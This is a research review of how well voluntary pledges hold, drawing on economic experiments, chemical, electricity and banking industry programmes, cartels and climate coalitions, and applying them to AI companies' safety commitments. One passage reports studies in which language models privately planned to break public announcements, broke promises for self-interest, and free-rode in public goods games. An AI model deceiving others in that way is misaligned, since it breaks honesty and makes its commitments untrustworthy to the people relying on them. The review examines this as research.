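For *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) recruited 240 students in Magdeburg, again in groups of six, and set the risk at 50%. In half of the groups, players announced twice during the game how much they planned to contribute, and everyone knew the announcements were not binding. Half of the groups also began unequally. For the first three rounds, the computer made three members pay €4 a round and the other three nothing, which left the "poor" with €28 and the "rich" with €40.

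| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Players mostly did what they had announced. After the second announcement, members of the equal groups had promised an average of €29.60 per group for the remaining rounds and paid €30. The unequal groups promised €32.60 and paid €31.80. Tavoni and colleagues call the improvement with pledges dramatic, but the sample is small, with ten groups in each condition. Across equal and unequal groups combined, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. If pledges had no effect, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

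The students had good reason to keep their word, because they knew exactly how much the group needed to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows that amount. They put 400 Magdeburg students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

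In the simplest version, every member lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. A student who expected the other nine to give 15 each could avoid the loss by giving 15 too, at a cost of €6, so keeping the promise was in everybody's interest if the others kept theirs. Twenty groups knew the threshold, though ten of them were unsure how large the loss would be. Eighteen of the 20 avoided the loss, and 98% of their members gave at least what they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one student gave far less than promised, and the other nine lost their money as well.

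For another 20 groups, a computerised wheel set the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips, only after everyone had contributed. Once a group had passed 100 chips, each extra €1 chip lowered the risk of disaster by one percentage point. A disaster cost a student €15 on average, so the lower risk was worth €0.15 to the chip's buyer, on top of the ordinary €0.05. The chip was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer, so each student did better by leaving the €1 chips to the others.

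All 20 groups crossed the threshold. Their members had pledged nearly 16 chips each on average, slightly more than the students who knew where the threshold was, but contributed only about half of that. Around four in five gave less than they had promised. Groups could not tell from the larger pledges what their members would do, and in a questionnaire, students said they used their proposals for the group target to get others to contribute.

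AI companies are in a situation much more like that of these last 20 groups than that of the others. Nobody knows how capable a model can become before a given safeguard fails, and the Seoul commitments let each company set its own threshold. If the experiment is a guide, companies that make such a pledge will promise generously and not keep their promises, even when all of them sincerely want to avoid a disaster. A pledge to do something specific by a fixed date, such as hiring auditors, avoids part of the problem because a company cannot hope that doing less will turn out to be enough.

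### Review by the other members

One possible remedy is for members to judge each other in public. The Paris climate agreement relies on a similar process, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* on 195 students in groups of five. Each group had 100 chips. Every member was certain to lose €20 if the group contributed 50 or fewer, and the probability of that loss fell steadily to zero as the contribution rose to 100. Members chose a target, made pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions they also graded each other on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect earnings.

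Review raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. The largest effect on contributions was in groups that expected grades at the end. They gave 19% more than groups without review, which lowered the average chance of disaster from 84% to 62%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

The timing of the grades also affected which students got good ones. When students graded each other right after the pledges, larger pledges earned better marks because the graders had nothing else to judge. When they graded at the end, students who had pledged a lot received worse marks, since many of them had given less than they promised. Students who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot might give a lot or a little. Governments and newspapers tend to praise AI companies on the day they sign, when only the size of the promise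 is visible. An audit a year later would be like the grades at the end, and in this experiment even those changed contributions only a little.

### Unequal stakes and broken promises

The shared goal was also worth different amounts to different members of Tavoni and colleagues' unequal groups. If everyone paid the same €2 a round for the rest of the game, the group would reach its goal and a rich player would end up with €26, compared with an average of €20 if the group gave up and took its chances. A poor player would get €14 either way. The rule looked fair, but half of the group had nothing to gain from it.

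Successful groups dealt with the inequality by having the rich pay more. By the end of the game, rich and poor members of these groups had contributed about €20 each, while in failing groups the rich had paid an average of €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups already paid more in the first round in which they had a choice, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failing groups. The players also disagreed about what was fair, with 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreeing that the rich should pay more.

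Inequality therefore did more damage than dishonesty in this experiment, because most players kept their promises and the groups that failed had not agreed on who should pay. But pledges helped the unequal groups most, perhaps because a rich player could use one to offer a larger share. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, by contrast, all the players were identical, and most of those facing an uncertain threshold still broke their promises. Members can therefore be dishonest even without divergent interests, if each gains by letting others do the work.

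The results from the unequal groups suggest asking what each signatory to an AI pledge gains from complying. A pledge that required signatories to be able to withdraw released models would put a publisher of open-weight models in the position of the poor players, or a worse one. The publisher might sign anyway and do as little as it could to comply, and the other signatories could probably change that more easily by sharing the burden than by accusing it of bad faith.

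### People and language models in an AI race

Two recent experiments used a game about AI development. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. Participants played in pairs, each running a company and choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moved a company forward faster and earned more right away. The company in front at the end won a prize but could lose all its earnings from the race, and this risk rose with its share of unsafe choices. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

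Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were no more careful at 90%. A separate measure of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

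This is the closest thing to a laboratory version of the contagion test, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their planned comparisons had failed, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause. The link with the rival's last move was weaker (p = 0.057) in their prespecified statistical model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others. The finding in the title, that players who fall behind take more risks, was significant in only one of their two fullest models. The game also had no pledges or sanctions, so it cannot show whether a promise would have interrupted the pattern.

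*Humans Are More Diverse* put language models into the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model mostly repeated a narrow range of strategies, while the human players used many. Small changes to the game's description also altered the results. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but after the researchers described its executive as a risk-taker, it took more risks when it was ahead. In a preliminary check, a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These simulations are therefore poor evidence of how real companies behave.

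Researchers can ask language models, unlike human subjects, to write down a private plan before they make a public promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Lie* with three frontier models in six repeated games. Most departures from an announcement were already in the model's private plan, including more than 90% of them where deception was most common. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, and the resulting differences in earnings appeared at the start and lasted all ten rounds.

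Human signatories can disagree in the same way. A company that thinks a pledge commits it to supporting regulation will fall behind one that reads the text literally, even if neither has lied.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents chose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. Early attacks remained common even when the agents could send each other public messages.

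### What the players could not do

In nearly all of these games, a player could harm the group only by contributing too little or by punishing somebody. Nobody could contribute all 20 tokens and then pay an outsider to change the rules. The strong results on punishment therefore apply to non-compliance that every member can see. They don't show whether people would punish a member who kept the promise in full but worked against it in another way.

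*Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) has the design closest to one in which members act through others. Milinski divided 18 players into six "countries" of three, so each party to the agreement was a small group with its own members to satisfy, as a company is. But the countries still had the usual task of paying into a common fund, and the players had no political fund or trade association to act for them.

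The players were mostly students, and each decided alone and risked tens of euros at most. A company's decision about delaying a release involves investors and lawyers and may put far more money at stake. Higher stakes could make cheating more tempting, or make members check on one another more closely.

In one respect, cooperating was harder in the laboratory than in the AI industry, because the players were anonymous and expected never to deal with one another again, while the heads of the leading AI companies know each other and expect to meet for years. Fehr and Gächter's results suggest that continuing contact helps. When players could not punish each other, groups that stayed together gave twice as much as groups whose members were reshuffled.

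## Statistical studies of pledges in other industries

The volunteers in those experiments had little at stake. Companies in other industries have signed environmental and safety pledges that could cost them a great deal, and researchers have compared what the signatories did next with what similar companies that didn't sign did. In three of these comparisons, which covered American chemical makers, American electricity companies and European banks, the signatories as a group did no better than the other companies.

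### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In the 1980s, accidents such as the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

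Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to follow certain procedures but let it choose its own targets, much as the Seoul commitments do. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company might comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded themselves every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

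In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

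From 1990 on, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. King and Lenox also compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between companies. Companies still improved more slowly while they were members, but the difference was no longer significant. This method draws only on companies that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 during those years. The evidence that members did worse is therefore fairly weak, but neither method gave any sign that they did better.

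The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. In the simplest company-level estimate, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect.

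The study is also limited to routine pollution, although accidents had done most to turn the public against the industry. King and Lenox left them out because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company. A statistical study of AI pledges would face the same difficulty, since the disasters that matter most would be the rarest.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

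### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

An average for all members can hide differences between them. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, looked for such differences among members of the Climate Challenge, an agreement between American electricity companies and the US Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. Each company chose its own commitment and reported on it every year. The department did not penalise companies that fell short, and any company could leave at any time.

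Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned companies, which generated 61% of the country's electricity. Sixty-two had helped to negotiate the programme and joined early, signing at an official ceremony in March 1995. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 never did. The researchers first estimated how likely each company was to join early, late or not at all, using factors such as its size, political surroundings and past spending on pollution controls. They then tested whether those probabilities predicted its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, allowing for its fuel mix and the age of its plants.

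Members as a whole did not cut their emissions significantly more than outsiders did, but early joiners did. Late joiners' emissions were, if anything, slightly higher than those of companies that never joined. It is unclear how much more the early joiners cut. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the difference at 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for all members, but in their worked example an early joiner cuts its emissions by 70%, from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Few electricity companies could manage that in four years, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

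Delmas and Montes-Sancho offer several reasons why late joiners did so little. In October 1996 the department announced that the participants had already promised reductions equal to 45% of what the United States had pledged at the 1992 world environmental summit. A company that joined after this could expect the programme to look successful whatever it did. Staying out had also become embarrassing. A non-profit listed the utility Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters partly because it had not joined. *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) had already found that late joiners to WasteWise, a government programme to reduce waste, failed to follow up on their promises.

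Early joiners had reason to object to members that did nothing. But leaving in protest would have attracted attention and might have brought down an agreement that they needed more than the late joiners did. In an earlier working paper, Delmas and Montes-Sancho warned that members that cooperate only symbolically may make the whole agreement less effective.

If AI pledges work in the same way, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments after the summit need closer checking than the original sixteen. But not all of the sixteen helped write the text, so they may not resemble the electricity companies that negotiated their own pledge.

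### Banks that promised net zero

Climate Challenge companies chose their own pledges, but the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which has since broken up, asked much more of its members. Each bank promised to align its lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. It had 18 months to set its first 2030 targets for the most polluting sectors it lent to, and four years to have a third party check them. The alliance could remove a bank that failed to report its progress. By 2024 it had more than 138 members, which held over 40% of the world's banking assets.

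*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses confidential European Central Bank records that cover nearly all company loans in the euro area from 2018 to 2023. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined the alliance. The study simultaneously compares lending before and after a bank joined, to targeted and other sectors, and by members and non-members. A before-and-after comparison alone would not show the pledge's effect, because a bank may lend less to oil companies only because they want to borrow less. The strictest version of the analysis includes only companies that borrowed from more than one bank, so that a change in how much a company wants to borrow affects members and non-members alike.

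They found that members did not move their lending away from the sectors they had promised to clean up. The best estimate is that members' lending to those sectors rose by about 1% relative to other banks, and the data rule out a cut of more than 2.7%. Members were also about 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to start lending to new customers in those sectors. Their lending to renewable power projects did not grow significantly faster than that of other banks.

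Sastry and colleagues also tested some banks' argument that it is better to keep lending to polluters and press them to change. They found that companies whose main lender had joined the alliance were no more likely to set a climate target of their own. Among 844 companies that must report verified emissions under the European carbon market, those borrowing mainly from members did not cut emissions significantly more than the rest. The emissions estimate is less precise than the one on lending and does not rule out an extra cut of about 7%.

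In an earlier draft, from January 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that member banks had reduced credit to the sectors they targeted. Banks without a pledge had changed their lending in much the same way, so the reduction alone does not show that the pledge was working.

The study covers only about two years after most of the banks joined, and ten of the 34 had set no sector targets by September 2023. Targets for 2030 could still have affected lending later. But the alliance was among the strictest climate initiatives for banks, with outside checks and the threat of removal, and it produced no measurable early change in lending.

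### Which companies sign, and how that can mislead

Two of the three programmes show adverse selection, in which a pledge attracts the companies with the most to hide. King and Lenox found that chemical companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they polluted more than similar companies or worked in dirtier branches of the industry. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to belong. Similarly, before the banking alliance existed, its future members averaged €446 billion in assets, compared with €30 billion for other banks, and lent nearly three times as large a share of their money to mining, a sector that includes coal, oil and gas.

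A polluting company may join because it has the most to learn, but it also has the most to gain from looking like everyone else, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Outsiders find it harder to tell a careless company from a careful one when both are members, and after an accident the careless company can argue that it followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection alongside free riding and moral hazard, the temptation to stop trying once inside. An association can reduce all three by expelling bad members, but only if it can detect them and is willing to act. In practice, trade associations rely more on embarrassment. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite research by Lenox and Jennifer Nash on meetings where members compare their progress, which puts pressure on managers who have fallen behind.

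Banks may also have benefited from signing. Sastry and colleagues found that members' ratings for environmental, social and governance performance, which some investors use to choose shares, rose by more than half a grade on average after the alliance began. The members' lending to polluters did not fall. The researchers measured the change in ratings only for members, so some of the rise may reflect better ratings for banks in general.

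The Climate Challenge attracted a different mix of companies. Its early joiners had spent more on pollution controls than other companies before the programme started, while its late joiners had spent less than companies that never joined. The department had suggested that participants might receive credit for their reductions under any future law, which gave companies that were already cutting emissions a reason to record their reductions.

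These patterns can make a pledge look better or worse than it is. Dirty companies often have cheap improvements left to make. In the chemical industry, the worst performers improved fastest whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would have overstated the effect of a programme that attracted them. A pledge also looks more effective than it is if companies join because they already plan to improve. But if it mainly attracts companies that have already made the easy improvements, their later progress will be slow, and the pledge may look useless even if they would have stopped improving altogether without it.

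All three studies try to correct for this. King and Lenox controlled for how dirty each company was to begin with, and also compared each company with itself over time. Delmas and Montes-Sancho modelled the decision to join, but this works well only if some of the things that lead a company to join have no other effect on its emissions. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. Those states may have pushed companies to cut emissions in other ways, so part of the early joiners' advantage may come from where they operated. The banking study has the strongest design, because it compares how members and non-members treated the same borrower.

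The most favourable evidence comes from *Walking the Talk?* (2025), a survey of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had stronger green practices than those that had not, and companies that borrowed from them were more likely to make green investments. Signing may have changed these banks, or greener banks may have been more willing to sign. A bank can also improve its green practices without lending any less to polluters, so this evidence doesn't show that signing reduces such lending.

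Researchers could not easily repeat these methods for AI. The chemical study compared 130 members with more than a thousand non-members, whereas most leading American AI developers have signed at least one pledge, leaving few similar companies for comparison.

### Signing a pledge while opposing a law

The electricity industry supported a pledge and opposed regulation as parts of one plan. President Clinton had promised in 1993 to return US emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his officials were considering a system of tradable emission limits. The industry's trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped create the Climate Challenge so that such rules would seem unnecessary. A year into the programme, its president, Tom Kuhn, said the industry would continue its voluntary work "while opposing government and international mandates".

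The government accepted the bargain. The Department of Energy said on the programme's website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". A 1995 German agreement went further. Industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2005, and in return the government signalled that it would not impose an energy tax. Under the shield test, a pledge is undermined if somebody uses it to keep stronger rules away. Both agreements meet that description from the start, except that keeping rules away was one of their openly stated purposes.

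The companies closest to this campaign also kept the pledge best. Members of the Edison Electric Institute and companies under more political pressure were more likely to join the Climate Challenge early, and only the early joiners' emissions fell faster than those of companies outside the program. How many members the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had in a company's home state made no difference to whether the company joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho take this as a sign that the companies wanted to head off regulation more than to please environmentalists.

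A company that wants to show that laws are unnecessary has a reason to make its voluntary programme work. On this reasoning, a signatory's opposition to AI legislation does not predict that it will neglect its safety promises, and may even predict that it will keep them while lawmakers are watching. That incentive could disappear if its campaign against legislation succeeds, because the company would no longer need to impress lawmakers. The public might also have gained more from a law that covered late joiners and companies that never joined.

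The Chemical Manufacturers Association began in 1872 as a group of sulphuric acid producers that wanted to protect themselves from harmful regulation, and it still resisted outside intervention when it ran the Responsible Care programme. One of the programme's ten principles was to work with government on "responsible laws, regulations and standards". This promise is hard to break, because a company can describe almost any lobbying as an effort to make a law more responsible.

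Jennifer Nash points out that a company can gain from a trade association's lobbying without joining the association. She found that associations adopted environmental codes mainly in industries that the public and government thought unsafe or unable to control themselves. King and Lenox note that a fishing community that limits its catch protects the fish it lives on, while the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which an association can improve without changing how much the industry pollutes.

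None of the three main studies measured members' lobbying spending, so they cannot show whether signatories that fund campaigns against regulation keep their promises less well than those that don't.

### How long agreements between rivals last

Cartels offer a longer record of rivals trying to keep promises to one another. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year, many others last five to ten years, and a few last for decades. Zhou, in *Evaluating Leniency*, gives an average of eight years for a sample of international cartels from the 1990s.

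These figures have a selection problem of their own. Most modern cartels are illegal and secret, so researchers often study those that prosecutors caught. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most estimates suggest that authorities uncover only 10% to 33% of cartels. Longer-lasting cartels have more time to be discovered, which would make the average duration too high, but the best-run cartels may never appear in the figures.

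Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating only occasionally breaks up cartels. Most often, cartels end because new competitors enter or members disagree about how to adapt the agreement when conditions change. Successful cartels prevent cheating mainly by monitoring each other, for example by selling through a joint agency or sending regular reports to a third party, because punishing cheaters with a price war is expensive for everyone. They also tend to have executives set policy and lower-level managers handle the frequent checks and negotiations.

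Cartels with more members are also harder to sustain in the simplest model, where n equal companies share a monopoly's profit and each receives 1/n of it in every round. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and gets nothing after the cartel collapses. The cartel holds if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two companies, 0.83 for six and 0.94 for sixteen. Real cartels do survive in industries with many companies, but Levenstein and Suslow report that these almost always depend on an industry association.

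Both common causes of failure apply to AI pledges. A pledge that slows its members down gives developers outside it a chance to catch up, and the technology changes so quickly that members would have to renegotiate their promises often. They could do so through a trade body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

But cartels raise their members' profits, an advantage that safety pledges usually lack. Each member gives up the extra money it could make by cheating and receives a share of the higher price in return. A company that delays a model to test it bears a cost immediately, and in return gets a better reputation, a smaller chance of disaster or less pressure for regulation, none of which shows up reliably in its accounts. Safety pledges should therefore be harder to sustain than cartels, unless slowing down together also saves the members money they would otherwise have spent on racing.

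A pledge may also last because it requires little of its members. Levenstein and Suslow describe cartels that formally existed for years with little lasting effect on prices. Responsible Care gained members between 1990 and 1996, but its members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies.

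## Coalitions whose members pulled apart, and two that held

None of the main statistical studies recorded what members of a pledge did outside it. Case histories can show this, because reporters and scholars have followed individual coalitions through their negotiations, public statements and departures. Two climate coalitions, one seeking a law and the other trying to change bank lending, lost important members and failed. Two other coalitions held. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and in 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments for seven months while they worked out safety rules.

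### The companies that asked for a climate law

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) grew out of talks that began in 2004 between Jeffrey Immelt, the chief executive of General Electric, and the heads of two environmental groups. It launched in January 2007, and by the end of 2008 it had 32 members, including three oil companies, several electricity companies that burned coal and five of the country's best-known environmental groups. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), which drew on more than 75 interviews, found that the companies expected Congress to limit greenhouse gases soon and wanted to influence how.

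Some members stood to profit. General Electric was the country's largest maker of wind turbines, and DuPont made fourteen of the products used in each one. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate carbon dioxide under existing law. Other members preferred a new federal system, which would replace the agency's rules and override those of the states. Jim Mulva, who ran the oil company ConocoPhillips, told investors that he didn't want each of the fifty states to have its own climate programme. Supporters of federal pre-emption of state AI laws now make the same argument.

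In *A Call for Action* (2007), USCAP's members asked Congress for a "cap and trade" law, which would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. They pledged to work for a programme "consistent with our principles at the earliest practicable date", but did not promise to cut their own emissions. The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 concern the companies' own conduct and contain no promise to support a law. A USCAP member that fought a climate bill therefore came much closer to breaking its word than an AI company that fights a safety bill.

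Still, the pledge was hard to break outright. USCAP worked by consensus, and where members couldn't agree, they chose wording that covered everybody. *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009) recommended cutting emissions to between 80% and 86% of their 2005 level by 2020, and a footnote allowed each member to lobby for its preferred number within that range. The environmental groups had originally wanted emissions 25% to 40% below the 1990 level by then. Emissions in 2005 were nearly 20% higher than in 1990, so the agreed range ran from about 5% below the 1990 level to slightly above it. Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme predicts this kind of dilution.

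Many of the companies also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute (API), the National Association of Manufacturers or the US Chamber of Commerce, all of which opposed climate legislation. After the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009, the API organised "Energy Citizens" rallies against it. Global Energy Monitor's *Energy Citizens* quotes a memo in which the API's head urged all members to help fill the rallies and offered to pay the initial costs. Shell refused to take part. ConocoPhillips, still a USCAP member, said nothing about the rallies but used its website to urge the public to write to senators against the bill, as Grist (2009) reported. The company wrote there that the country needed a federal climate law but that this one "fell short". Caterpillar, which makes construction and mining equipment, had withdrawn its support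 on the day of the House vote.

Other members dealt with the same conflict by leaving the lobby groups. In September 2009 Duke Energy left a coal industry group because of the group's stance on the bill, and the California utility PG&E left the US Chamber of Commerce, according to BusinessGreen's *US Cap*. Duke stayed with the pledge even though it burned a great deal of coal. Membership of a hostile trade association was therefore a poor guide to which side a company would choose.

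On 16 February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar let their memberships in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) lapse, as Roll Call's *Three Commercial Giants Depart U.S. Climate Action Partnership* (2010) reported. ConocoPhillips (2010) said that leaving would help it seek "fair and equitable treatment" for transport and its customers. The dispute was over how many permits refiners would get free, since USCAP's own blueprint had already recommended that fuel suppliers hand in permits for the carbon in the fuel they sold. ConocoPhillips thought the 2% that refiners got in the House bill was too little. Some months earlier, oil companies had circulated a plan within USCAP to charge drivers a carbon fee instead, but the group apparently never adopted it, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership*. Shell stayed in.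 In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill.

Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, concludes from a case study of this fight that industry mobilised mainly to keep things as they were, but also joined the coalition to shape a law that might pass anyway. The timing of the exits fits this reading, since companies that had joined for that purpose would have had little reason to stay once a law became unlikely. In January 2010 the Democrats lost a Senate seat they needed for the 60 votes to bring a bill to a vote, and the three companies left the following month.

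The rival view is that the members did want a law, but a cheaper one. Center for Public Integrity's *Climate Change Lobby* described USCAP as wanting Congress to act as long as lawmakers minimised its members' costs. On the Cambridge Core blog's *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?* (2018), a scholar who had studied the same period replied to Grumbach that oil companies own a lot of natural gas, and a price on carbon would help gas take customers from coal. Business support for climate action also grew after 2010, and in 2017 ExxonMobil and Chevron urged President Trump to stay in the Paris climate agreement. This later support is weak evidence, because each country sets its own target under that agreement, so a company could endorse it without accepting any particular cost. The oil companies' plan for a fuel fee is better evidence, because a company that wanted no law had little reason to design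 a way of paying for one.

Both readings can be true of the same company. A company that prefers a cheap law to an expensive one, and no law to either, will bargain inside the coalition while a law looks likely and campaign against the bill once the bill looks beatable. Outsiders can't tell that it prefers no law until the threat of one recedes, and by then it has already helped write the bill.

The members who left probably did not cause the legislation to fail. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, gives more weight to the Republican Party's move to the right, the Senate's 60-vote rule and regional divisions among Democrats. By the end, no Republican senator would back any version of the bill. Bartosiewicz and Miley add the recession, President Obama's decision to put health care first and the environmental groups' late start in the Senate. Lobbying spending was also uneven. Oil and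 gas companies spent a record $175 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2009, while USCAP itself spent nearly $2.7 million on climate lobbying from 2008 to 2010.

The coalition may have weakened the bill more while it held together. Early in 2009 Henry Waxman, the Democrat whose committee wrote the House bill, urged Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund to push for deeper cuts than USCAP had proposed. Krupp replied that the companies would be flexible if they got free permits, and Waxman was surprised to hear an industry argument from an environmentalist. The bill that passed gave away 85% of the permits. Some of the environmental groups later told Bartosiewicz and Miley that they regretted how much it had conceded.

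### The banks that left their climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance asked its members to bring their own lending into line with net-zero emissions. It began in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members' environmental ratings rose, which suggests that membership improved a bank's standing with some investors.

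The members set more than 500 sector targets, according to UNEP FI, the UN body that hosted the alliance. But euro-area loan records show that in their first two years or so they did not move lending away from the sectors they had targeted.

The alliance broke up for a different reason. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust rules, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The alliance began losing members soon after Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024 on a promise to expand oil and gas production, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Six large American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, followed by Canadian and Japanese banks. The alliance also lost major members in Britain, according to the Washington Examiner's *International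 climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*.

The banks' interests had probably been fairly similar until the election split them by country. American banks now faced hostile officials at home for belonging to the group, while European banks risked much less by staying. Leaving a pledge normally brings bad press, but an American bank in early 2025 could expect some of the most powerful politicians in its country to welcome its exit. If a future government disliked an AI pledge, the signatories might find it just as easy to leave.

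The alliance tried to adapt earlier in 2025 by softening the language of its climate goals, according to Chronicle India's *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). On 27 August its steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with published guidance (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed immediately on 3 October. Banks can still use the guidance, but they are no longer members who can be held to it.

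The sequence of departures followed by weaker rules could be contagion, or the same election could have changed the calculations of every bank with a large American business, whatever its competitors did. The asset managers' equivalent of the alliance had suspended its activities earlier in 2025, shortly after BlackRock left it (ESG Dive, 2025), which is also consistent with either explanation.

The alliance could remove members, which might have worried a bank that valued its membership but could not deter one that wanted to leave.

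### The nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the institute, takes its title from their reason for joining. The public and the government would blame the whole industry for an accident at the worst-run plant, so every company had a stake in how the others operated.

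The companies were also tied together financially. If an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, the Price-Anderson Act requires every company with a commercial reactor to contribute to the bill. A report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, discusses how heavy these payments might become.

Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) agreed to meet its operating standards and to open their plants to its inspectors. Inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies. The institute grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but the heads of the other companies learn who is doing badly. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to speak frankly, but it means outsiders have to rely on the institute's word.

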